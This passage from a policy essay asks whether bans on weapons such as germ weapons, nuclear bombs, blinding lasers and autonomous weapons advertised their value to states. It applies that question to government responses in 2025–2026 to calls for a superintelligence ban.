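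As in Ishii's case, a well-connected scientist told his superiors that foreigners were ahead, and a scientific institution stood to gain if they believed him. China's science ministry had a similar interest in the 2017 AI plan. Officials deciding whether to fund a technology hear about it largely from the people who would receive the money.

The Convention probably affected how the programme was organised more than whether it existed. Because the new work was illegal, the leadership hid much of it in institutes that looked civilian, and those institutes needed some real civilian work as cover. A state could similarly hide a prohibited superintelligence project inside permitted AI research.

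The Soviet case is weak evidence that a ban advertises a weapon's value. The programme was already more than forty years old, no known decision cites the treaty as a reason to think biological weapons were valuable, and scientific lobbying and distrust of the Americans better explain the programme's expansion. But the case is very strong evidence that a state will sign a ban it does not mean to keep, and supporters of a ban should worry about that more than about the Ishii case.

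### Whether the nuclear treaty made the bomb a badge of rank

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, divides its members into two classes. Five states had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, although they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

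Critics say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty advertises the bomb, because the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A government that wants to be treated as a great power can see that all five have nuclear weapons. India refused to join the treaty, and its officials denounced it as nuclear apartheid. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament that nuclear status was "India's due, the right of one-sixth of humankind".

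This is better evidence than anything in the other two cases, because a head of government described the bomb on the record as a matter of rank. But Indian leaders had been attacking the treaty since the 1960s, and India had begun preliminary work on a nuclear explosive after China's first test in October 1964, four years before the treaty opened for signature. China had also defeated India in a border war in 1962, which gave India a motive unrelated to rank.

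The bomb also carried prestige long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted it. In 1946 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told a cabinet committee just after his American counterpart had lectured him that Britain must have the bomb, with a Union Jack on top of it. France under Charles de Gaulle treated its first test, in 1960, as proof that it was a great power again. The treaty may later have formalised the status that came with the bomb.

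#### Sagan's account

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that scholars relied too heavily on one explanation of these motives, that states build the bomb when a rival threatens them. He added two others. In one, scientists, soldiers and politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests at home. In the other, international norms determine how having the bomb reflects on a country, and leaders build it or give it up for that reason.

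Sagan attributes India's first nuclear test, in 1974, largely to domestic politics. Nuclear scientists had lobbied for it for many years, a very small group around Indira Gandhi made the decision, and the test briefly revived the popularity of a government in trouble. If he is right, even India is an awkward example for the treaty's critics, because its scientists and prime minister had domestic motives for the test.

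Sagan's argument about norms is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed how much prestige nuclear weapons brought. He compares France around 1960 with Ukraine in the early 1990s. When France tested its bomb, it joined a club of only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep them. But by then most countries had joined the treaty, and the states best known for resisting it or secretly breaking it were outcasts such as Iraq and North Korea. Keeping the weapons would have put Ukraine in their company. Giving them up and joining the treaty, as it did in 1994, let the new country present itself as a respectable European state.

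The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supposedly made nuclear weapons a mark of status, also let governments gain standing by going without them. How much this influenced Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons on its territory is open to dispute. Russia controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine did not have a usable arsenal. The United States offered money and threatened isolation, and Ukraine received assurances about its borders in return. Sagan recognized that these pressures could also explain the decision, and argued that the norm against proliferation made them more effective. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 have since made the standing gained through restraint less attractive.

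If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had mainly advertised the bomb, one would expect more states to have sought it after 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Five are the treaty's recognised powers, and Israel had probably assembled its first devices by 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea followed, as did South Africa, which later dismantled its few bombs. The low count makes a large advertising effect unlikely, but it does not prove that the treaty worked, because American security guarantees and the expense of the bomb surely account for part of the restraint.

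India's complaints are still reasonable evidence that an unequal ban can make a weapon more desirable to states that resent being in the lower class. That resentment comes from the exemption, so a treaty that forbade the bomb to everyone would have given Vajpayee no recognised rank to claim. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would exempt nobody who wanted to develop superintelligence. But if a conditional ban led to the single sanctioned builder that Dean Ball fears, whoever ran that project would hold a position like that of the five recognised nuclear powers, and excluded governments might resent it for the same reason.

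#### The rush before a deadline

A later nuclear treaty shows another way a ban can increase activity. In 1995 and 1996, while diplomats were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, France and China carried out several more, then stopped and signed the treaty. India prepared a test in 1995 but called it off after American satellites detected the preparations. It refused to sign the treaty in 1996 and tested two years later.

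France and China already wanted the test data before the negotiations, and they knew that their chance to collect it was about to end. AI developers could behave the same way if a legislature announced a date after which large training runs would be illegal. A jump in spending in the months before that date would not show that the ban had made anyone want superintelligence more.

### Why the striking stories are over-represented

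Forty-four delegations attended the Geneva conference that produced the Protocol. Officials in any of those governments could have drawn the inference attributed to Ishii, but the story is about only one officer. Nobody tells stories about officers elsewhere who read the text and dismissed germ weapons as disgusting or impractical.

Those officers are missing because historians work backward from programmes, which leave budgets, buildings, victims and sometimes defendants. An official who loses interest in a weapon usually leaves nothing, and if she writes a memo advising against it, nobody has a reason to look for it. Even al-Zawahiri's message about biological weapons became public only because he had started a programme and a reporter happened to buy the computer it was on.

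An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose 100 officials hear about a ban. Five become keener on the weapon, 15 become less keen, and 80 don't change their minds. Suppose historians later discover 40% of the cases in which interest rose, because some of those led to programmes, but only 2% of those in which it fell. On average they will find two officials who became keener (5 × 0.4) and 0.3 who became less keen (15 × 0.02). Increases will then make up about 87% of the recorded changes of mind, but only a quarter of the real ones.

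Retelling is a second filter, because the irony of a ban inspiring the thing it forbids makes such stories memorable. The explanation that Unit 731 arose from a medical school's efforts to avoid cuts is at least as well supported as the one about the Protocol, but it is less memorable. People who repeat the more memorable story also tend to leave out its qualifications, as happened with Tsuneishi's "It is said".

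Some of the bias instead hides cases in which a ban raised interest. States hide weapons programmes, and an official who was inspired by a ban has good reason not to admit it. The Japanese army burned its files, and many of the Soviet decisions of the 1970s remain secret, so the Moscow archives may hold the evidence the objector expects. Supporters of bans also choose their examples selectively, favouring treaties that seem to have worked.

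Starting from the bans instead of the weapons programmes avoids both kinds of selection. Someone who looks for the cause of Unit 731 will find the Protocol, but someone who follows all 44 governments forward from the Protocol will find Japan along with a much larger number of countries that never built a germ weapon.

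## Cases where a ban or talks lowered interest or changed nothing

A few attempted bans are documented well enough to trace what happened afterward. In some of these cases, interest fell or did not change.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. It would destroy its stocks, limit its research to defence, and support a British draft treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention.

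Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing for this since 1963. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 2001) describes how much the military had to give up. In the 1950s it secretly released non-infectious aerosols 173 times over Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg to estimate how many anthrax bombs it would need to attack a Soviet city. A factory in Arkansas produced germ weapons from 1954 until 1969. In 1968 the military tested such weapons on animals at sea in the South Pacific.

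#### Meselson's argument

Meselson came to the subject as a summer consultant at the government's new arms control agency. He told the story at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. On a tour of Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare centre in Maryland, he asked a colonel about a seven-storey building with fake windows. The colonel said the army made anthrax spores there because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons.

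Meselson thought that was the best possible reason to stop. The United States benefited from strategic weapons being expensive, because it could afford them and almost nobody else could. It should above all avoid introducing the world to a "super cheap strategic weapon". As he put it in 2001, the Americans were pioneering a technology that others could copy fairly easily, and many states might then threaten destruction on a scale otherwise limited to a few major powers.

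Part of that danger was technical, since a pioneer solves problems that imitators can then skip. The rest was advertising, because the world's strongest military power was showing that it thought germ weapons were worth having. Some of this was in print. Meselson, in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, told senators in April 1969 about an army field manual that disguised diseases with invented names such as "Toledo infection". A 1962 edition had graphs showing how many germ bomblets an aircraft had to drop to cover a given area, by day or by night.

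The objection that a ban would advertise superintelligence's strategic value depends on comparing the ban with silence. In 1969 the United States' alternative to renouncing germ weapons was to keep making them, which would have advertised them more. Much the same is true of superintelligence as long as large companies announce that they are building it and an official American commission recommends a race.

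#### How officials described the weapons

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the programme in the spring of 1969, and Nixon's government began one in May. In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the results in a top-secret paper. They wrote that germ weapons were cheap, that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, and that virtually any industrial nation could make them. But they concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. In an all-out nuclear war the weapons would probably be redundant, and retaliation with germs would come too late to achieve anything. The staff knew of no country that considered germ weapons important to its security. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping the full programme.

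The staff counted uncontrollability as a military defect, as supporters of a superintelligence ban hope defence ministries will. But the army thought it had the problem under control. Meselson told the senators that the army considered only diseases it believed could not spread from person to person. He was less confident, because germs released on a large scale might emerge from the target population more contagious. The army's planners resembled the official who hears that nobody can control superintelligence but trusts her own engineers to do so.

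The judgment that germ weapons had little use also depended on which country was making it. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need anthrax to deter anyone. Meselson told the senators that germ weapons were useless between nuclear powers but held "certain advantages for poor countries, small countries". If the United States told the world that the weapons were not worth having, that would be true for the United States but would mislead the governments it most wanted to discourage.

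Jonathan Tucker studied Nixon's decision to renounce germ weapons for years. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, he found it plausible that American planners feared these weapons could become a "poor man's atomic bomb". On that account, Nixon was sending other countries a "(misleading) political message" that germ weapons had little military use, although secret field trials had shown how many people they could kill.

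Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", conceding that they are powerful. In the worked example, this is evidence for U (powerful but uncontrollable), and it came from a state that was giving up its own lead.

His government also changed its vocabulary. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) dropped the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and renamed the germ work "The Biological Research Program". According to a summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird had pressed for the change at a staff meeting because the old term lumped two separate programmes together.

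#### Lobbying in private

Meselson worried about what Bostrom would later call an attention hazard. He told Statecraft that a warning about germ weapons might lead someone who had never thought about them to find them "quite interesting", and that press articles about the danger may do more harm than good. He therefore wrote mostly for private readers. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists two of his papers from those months, on the Geneva Protocol and on toxins, as "private circulation".

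He could work this way because he used to eat lunch in the same Harvard building as Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser. He doubts that most people, even distinguished ones, could reach top officials so easily. Even he could not keep everything quiet. In January 1970, two months after Nixon's announcement, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed parts of his Senate testimony, including the remark about poor countries and a warning that testing live germ weapons in the field would be "a menace to the entire human species". Anyone could now read that germ weapons suited countries without nuclear ones. The Congressional Record reprinted his toxin paper the next month.

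#### What interest did next

American interest in germ weapons fell, at least as measured by stocks and factories, but much of it had gone before Nixon renounced them. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting the air force, the army or the navy to want any of its weapons. He overstates this a little, since he had written in 2001 that the military adopted one strain of tularemia, or rabbit fever, as a standard lethal agent and stockpiled several others. The renunciation was as much a result of low interest as a cause of it. Tucker names criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam as another likely motive.

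The results abroad were mixed. Soviet officials thought Nixon's announcement was a hoax and expanded their own programme. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) discusses the decision's unintended consequences, and the Soviet reaction was surely the worst result. Iraq and South Africa also started biological weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, but no known evidence links either programme to the announcement. An undated post-Cold War brief from Foreign Policy In Focus puts the number of countries suspected of having or wanting such programmes at 10 to 12.

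This apparent rise since 1969 rests on a poor comparison, because "suspected of wanting" is a loose standard and, by the council staff's own account, American intelligence on germ weapons in 1969 was very limited. Biology had also become easier in the meantime. The episode shows that a leading power can renounce a weapon very publicly without setting off a visible rush for it, but it gives little reason to think that the renunciation made other governments want the weapon less.

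### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from a kilometre or more away. Human Rights Watch identified about ten American projects in 1995. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M-16 rifle. The US Army said it was for targeting enemy optics, but it could also blind anyone looking through them. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, exhibited a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs and advertised its ability to injure the human eye.

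Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban on blinding lasers since the late 1980s. The Pentagon resisted until 1 September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol with the same prohibition. That month the US Army cancelled the rifle laser, which was about to enter production. China joined the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000, after about two dozen units, though evidence about the Chinese production run is limited.

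Low military value explains part of this. A soldier who fires a blinding laser cannot easily tell whether it has worked, smoke or goggles may defeat it, and a bullet disables an enemy more reliably. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer these lasers, but not to develop or keep them, so an army that wanted them could have built up a stock without violating it.

But the weapon's low value does not explain the timing of its cancellation. The US Army had known about smoke and goggles for years and was still ready to buy it. The Army cancelled within weeks of Perry's order, which he gave just before the Vienna conference. The most likely explanation is that the ban ended a project that was already marginal. The campaign here had the opposite effect from the one in the worked example of the doubtful official, which got a marginal project funded.

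The Pentagon also had a selfish reason that Meselson would have recognised. American forces depended heavily on pilots and on soldiers using magnifying sights, so they would have been hurt more than most other militaries if cheap laser weapons had spread.

The United States and China both kept dazzlers, lasers that are aimed at people's eyes but meant to blind only for a moment, which the protocol on blinding lasers allows. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that lasers shone from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. The prohibited lasers almost disappeared while spending on permitted ones continued. This substitution is easily mistaken for evidence that the ban advertised the prohibited weapon's value.

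Campaigners spent most of a decade publicly warning that a portable device could blind a whole platoon, but no government is known to have started a programme because of these warnings.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, acting for the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that countries outlaw and destroy the bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto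 it in the Security Council.

The Soviet Union was already working on an atomic bomb when the United States publicly proposed to prohibit the most powerful weapon in existence. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee with enormous resources to build the bomb. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheap methods. He had information from his spies and an official technical history that the Americans had published in August 1945, which the Soviet authorities printed in Russian in 30,000 copies. The Soviet Union completed its bomb after the American proposal, but that order of events alone does not show that the proposal prompted the Soviet effort.

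The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb in August 1949. No known decision between those dates suggests that Baruch's speech made Stalin want the bomb more. The speech did raise the question of whether the Americans meant to inspect Soviet territory while keeping their own monopoly. That gave Moscow a reason to refuse the deal, but Stalin had already decided to build the bomb.

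This is what the worked example predicts for a convinced state, but it is a weak test because a programme already running at full speed could not have shown an advertising effect even if there had been one. The comparison also applies only to a government that is already racing, and Beijing did not seem to be racing in October 2025.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and armies have since spent far more on such weapons. Whether the campaign contributed to this increase is debatable.

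The case for an advertising effect begins with the Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence. In 2015 it released an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. They warned that the weapons needed no rare materials, that every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Meselson had made nearly the same argument about anthrax, but privately, to officials. In 2017 the institute backed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students. The film was a warning, but it also showed a cheap and precise weapon that worked perfectly every time.

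Still, no official is known to have cited the letter or the film as a reason to buy weapons, and there are better explanations for the spending. The Pentagon issued its main directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before the campaign began. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed Armenian armoured vehicles in 2020, and other militaries studied the footage. When the Pentagon announced a plan in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems, officials said they needed to offset China's advantage in numbers.

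Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024. Human pilots steered most of them by radio, and each side in the war learned to jam the other's signals, so software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact is valuable. The Pentagon, which requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget, probably didn't need a film to suggest the idea.

Those rival causes are strong enough to hide either a small advertising effect or a small restraining one. So if campaigners say that armies would have removed human control faster without their campaign, nobody can disprove it.

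Talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a ban whose effect on states' interest could be observed. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the same UN convention that contains the blinding laser protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to continue work on the subject, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. That year, negotiators were working on a draft they call the rolling text, with a mandate to finish in time for the convention's review conference in November.

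Part of the difficulty in the autonomous weapons talks is that states define the term differently. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In his Senate testimony, Meselson had quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that "no gas" is a simple rule both sides can recognise, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Most governments in the autonomous weapons talks face a similar problem because they are negotiating over how much autonomy to allow.

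### The historical cases compared

The table lists these cases and the earlier ones by date. In some cases there was no ban, and a government or a group of experts drew attention to a technology in another way.

| Case | What was banned or warned of | What the audience already knew | Did the sender call it useful? | What interest did next | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (Ishii) | Using gas and germs in war | Germany had used germs for sabotage | No | Perhaps rose in one officer; his army followed years later | Hearsay |
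| Physicists' silence, 1940–42 (Flerov) | No ban; journals withheld fission papers | Spies had supplied British reports | Said nothing | Rose in one physicist; Moscow resumed research | Good for Flerov, weak for Stalin |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National control of atomic weapons | Hiroshima, and much of the method | Yes, by having used it | No visible change | Good, but the programme was already at full speed |
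| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear powers | The bomb's power and prestige | Yes, in effect: five states kept theirs | Resentment in India; few new nuclear states | Good on resentment, mixed on interest |
| US renunciation, 1969 | American germ weapons | Most industrial states could make them | No | Ended in the US, grew in the Soviet Union, unclear elsewhere | Good for the US, poor for the rest |
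| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 (Soviet Union) | Developing or having germ weapons | Moscow had a programme over 40 years old | No | Rose sharply | Strong on the growth, weak on the treaty as its cause |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Using or transferring blinding lasers | Several armies had prototypes | Mostly no; campaigners stressed cruelty | Fell; dazzlers continued | Good for the US, thin for China |
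| Nuclear test ban, 1995–96 | All nuclear tests | Everything | Yes, in effect | A burst of tests, then a halt in France and China | Good |
| Bioterrorism warnings, 1997–99 (al-Zawahiri) | No ban; public alarm about germs | The idea was public but al-Qaeda had neglected it | Yes: easy and deadly | Rose; a programme costing $2,000 to $4,000 | Very good on the cause |
| Warnings about superintelligence, 2000–15 | No ban; talk of extinction | Researchers knew the idea, most investors did not | Yes, and some urged people to build it safely | Rose among some founders and funders | The word of interested parties |
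| Autonomous weapons campaign, since 2013 | Weapons without human control | The Pentagon had a policy already | Partly: cheap and effective | Rose steeply | Good on the rise, poor on the campaign's part in it |
| White House AI reports, 2016 | No ban; a recommendation | Beijing had several technology plans | Yes | Rose; a national plan in 2017 | Fair, with AlphaGo as a rival cause |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Selling top AI chips to China | AI and chips were already priorities | Yes, in effect | Chip spending rose; no visible superintelligence programme | Good on spending, weak on motive |

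### What separates the outcomes

Thirteen cases that people happened to write about are no basis for counting wins. They do differ in ways that bear on superintelligence.

The effect seems to depend most on how much the audience already believed. Stalin already knew how important the bomb was in 1946, while al-Zawahiri was learning about a subject that was new to him. Chinese officials in 2016 were in between.

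It also matters whether the sender made the technology sound worth having. The American bioterrorism warnings did so by accident and the White House reports did so on purpose, and interest rose after both. Nixon and Perry described the weapons they gave up as bad ones. Ishii is an exception if the story about him is true, because he found a recommendation in a text that contained none. The sender also has to be believed, and Moscow did not believe Nixon.

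The favourable cases share a weakness, because in each one the sender had come to think it could manage without the weapon. The United States had nuclear bombs in place of anthrax, and armies had rifles and dazzlers in place of blinding lasers. Most proposed superintelligence bans would leave states plenty of AI that they can control. An official who thinks superintelligence uncontrollable would find that a good substitute, but one who thinks it controllable and decisive would not. No government has yet said about superintelligence what the council staff said about germ weapons.

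Lobbies also matter. Ishii, the Soviet biologists and India's nuclear scientists all had projects to promote and patrons who would listen. In 1969, Fort Detrick could hardly find anyone who wanted its biological weapons. Superintelligence is much closer to the first group than to Fort Detrick because some of the richest companies in the world back it.

A ban can also restrain people who still believe in the weapon. A friend of Meselson's who had negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for the Soviet Union described to him a committee whose members all want a secret programme and know that nobody can inspect for it. Then the foreign ministry's representative asks what will happen to the talks if the other side finds out. Without a treaty, he would have much less reason to raise the question. But a treaty did not stop the Soviet leadership in the 1970s, which created Biopreparat to keep its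 programme secret.

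## What governments did after the ban calls of October 2025

Governments have had more than a year to react to the calls for a superintelligence ban, so the objection can be tested on the technology itself. Several governments became much more active on AI between 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its statement, and December 2026. The table lists their main acts and statements, with the reasons officials gave. The American government now uses "Super Intelligence", capitalized, as its name for AI of every kind.

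| Date | Government | What it did or said | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | United States | Launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science | A "race for global technology dominance" |
| December 2025 | United States | Ordered a single national policy on AI | Leadership in AI brings security and "dominance across many domains" |
| 2 June 2026 | United States | Expanded federal oversight of advanced AI | Advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new security problems |
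| 22–23 September 2026 | United States | Rejected international control of AI at the United Nations | America leads, and each country should regulate for itself |
| 23 September 2026 | China | Called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation | AI should not belong only to the rich |
| 23 September 2026 | Britain | Promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency | Technology companies cannot be left to protect the public |
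| 24–25 September 2026 | United States and China | Agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Common threats; keeping AI under human control |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | Renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents | "Artificial" undersells the technology |
| 4 October 2026 | United States | Created the Super Intelligence Force | "The risk of not being first is high" |

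No one in the right-hand column cites a proposed ban as a reason to want superintelligence. American officials discussed restraint only to reject it, which does not count under the second of the three tests because they had been seeking dominance in AI since well before October 2025. Timing and rival causes take longer to check.

### A second Manhattan Project?

Thirty-three days after the institute's statement, Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission. In its opening section, he justified the mission by the race for dominance (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). He also called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (advance copy, Federal Register, 2025). Because a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs had asked for a prohibition only a month earlier, the sequence closely fits the objection that calls for a ban advertise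 superintelligence's strategic value to states.

The programme is more modest than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The Energy Department and its laboratories did grow out of that project, but the mission would use federal scientific data to train AI models for research. It would also create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of a scientist's work, which might worry someone who fears that AI will soon improve itself. But the mission is a plan to use AI in science, so it does not meet the first test, which requires interest in superintelligence itself.

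The idea for the mission also predated the institute's statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the mission cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had recommended investing in AI-enabled science and building "world-class data sets". The fact sheet also lists AI orders that Trump had signed in January, April, July and September. With a new order every two or three months, another was likely to follow the statement fairly soon, regardless of its content. Even the Manhattan Project comparison was a year old, since the congressional commission on China had used it in November 2024.

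In his next order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump likewise described American leadership in AI as promoting security and dominance.

The order of 2 June 2026 is harder to classify. In The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order responded to fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It requires agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems and asks for access to new models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. It also gave the body responsible for securing national defence networks 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. In the text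 printed by the Federal Register (2026), Trump also presented these measures as good for "our global AI dominance".

A government worried about AI asked for earlier access to the models. This shows increased state interest, and officials will learn much from that access about what the models can do. But their stated worry was what existing models could do to computer networks, which they could observe without a petition.

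### The new name

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The timing makes it look as though Trump claimed superintelligence for the nation soon after Sanders tried to outlaw it.

The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces in full, does not mention the bill, the institute or any other proposal for a ban. It covers correspondence, websites, reports and other documents, and does not start a programme. For now it keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, and so includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for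 Congress to consider.

Trump had also wanted to change the name for a long time, although he was slow to settle on a new one:

- In July 2025, three months before the institute's statement, he told an AI summit in Washington that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and that "we should change the name", as reported in The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*.
- Late in 2025 he suggested "supreme intelligence" but left the choice to the industry, if the Romanian news site behind Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă* is right. It gives no details.
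- On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence*.
- On 22 September he called for "super intelligence" in his speech to the UN General Assembly, because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* dates his public promotion of the term to that week.

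He was therefore using the name a day before Sanders introduced the bill, so the introduction cannot have given him the idea. The announcement on 3 September might have, since it put the word in the headlines for weeks. But "super intelligence" was not among the three names in his poll of 19 September, which would be odd if he had already picked it up from the Act. He could also have got the word from AI companies, which had been using it for years.

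Even if the Act did suggest the word to him, that would be an advertising effect only if he also came to want the technology more. He might instead have wanted to take the word away from his opponents, since a bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a bill to ban chatbots if every federal chatbot is called "super intelligence." There is no evidence that he planned this, and he may have had a simpler motive, because AI had become unpopular. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions the Sanders and Casar bill alongside the order, but the reporter made that connection, not the White House.

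The renaming may itself advertise superintelligence abroad. The State Department has told its diplomats to use "super intelligence" in all communications, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. Officials in a country with doubts about superintelligence will now hear from American ambassadors that the United States has super intelligence, that it leads the world in it, and that it will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, with no warning about losing control. This is a purer advertisement than the Act, and it comes from a more powerful sender.

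Trump wants the new name used even more widely. On 27 October he promised to ban the term "AI" from "all relevant documents, and everything else" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"*, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the renaming order, Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

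It is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups, churches and operators of critical infrastructure, and to review how agencies find out about AI-related breaches and failures. Within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027, it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should have in overseeing it. Its announced tasks do not include building anything.

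Trump's choice of a spy chief, Jay Clayton, as AI czar suggests that he regards AI as a security matter. Clayton's explanation of his job comes closer to the objection than anything else American officials said in this period. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, also quotes him as saying that not being first would increase "the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would make those risks easier to deal with.

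This is the third step of the objection, in which belief in a technology's power becomes fear of coming second. It also resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that danger is a reason to lead. Clayton's example shows that a senior official can hear a year of warnings about AI and conclude that his country should hurry, but it doesn't show that a ban campaign led him there. He blamed adversaries, which he named to CNBC after the group's first meeting as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The dangers he described were mostly attacks on computer systems, water, electricity and communications, which "superintelligence amplifies", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He was using the word in Trump's sense. An official who worries about a North Korean attack on the power grid can want better AI than North Korea's without having any view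 on machines that surpass people.

The first meeting, in mid-October, was mostly about risk. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), another conservative source, reports that the group adopted its charter and commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said the group had also agreed on how to carry out the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. In that voluntary accord, the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

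### The Security Council

The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September, the day Sanders introduced his bill. It had first discussed the subject in 2023 and did so again in 2024, but this meeting had different briefers. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of a UN scientific panel.

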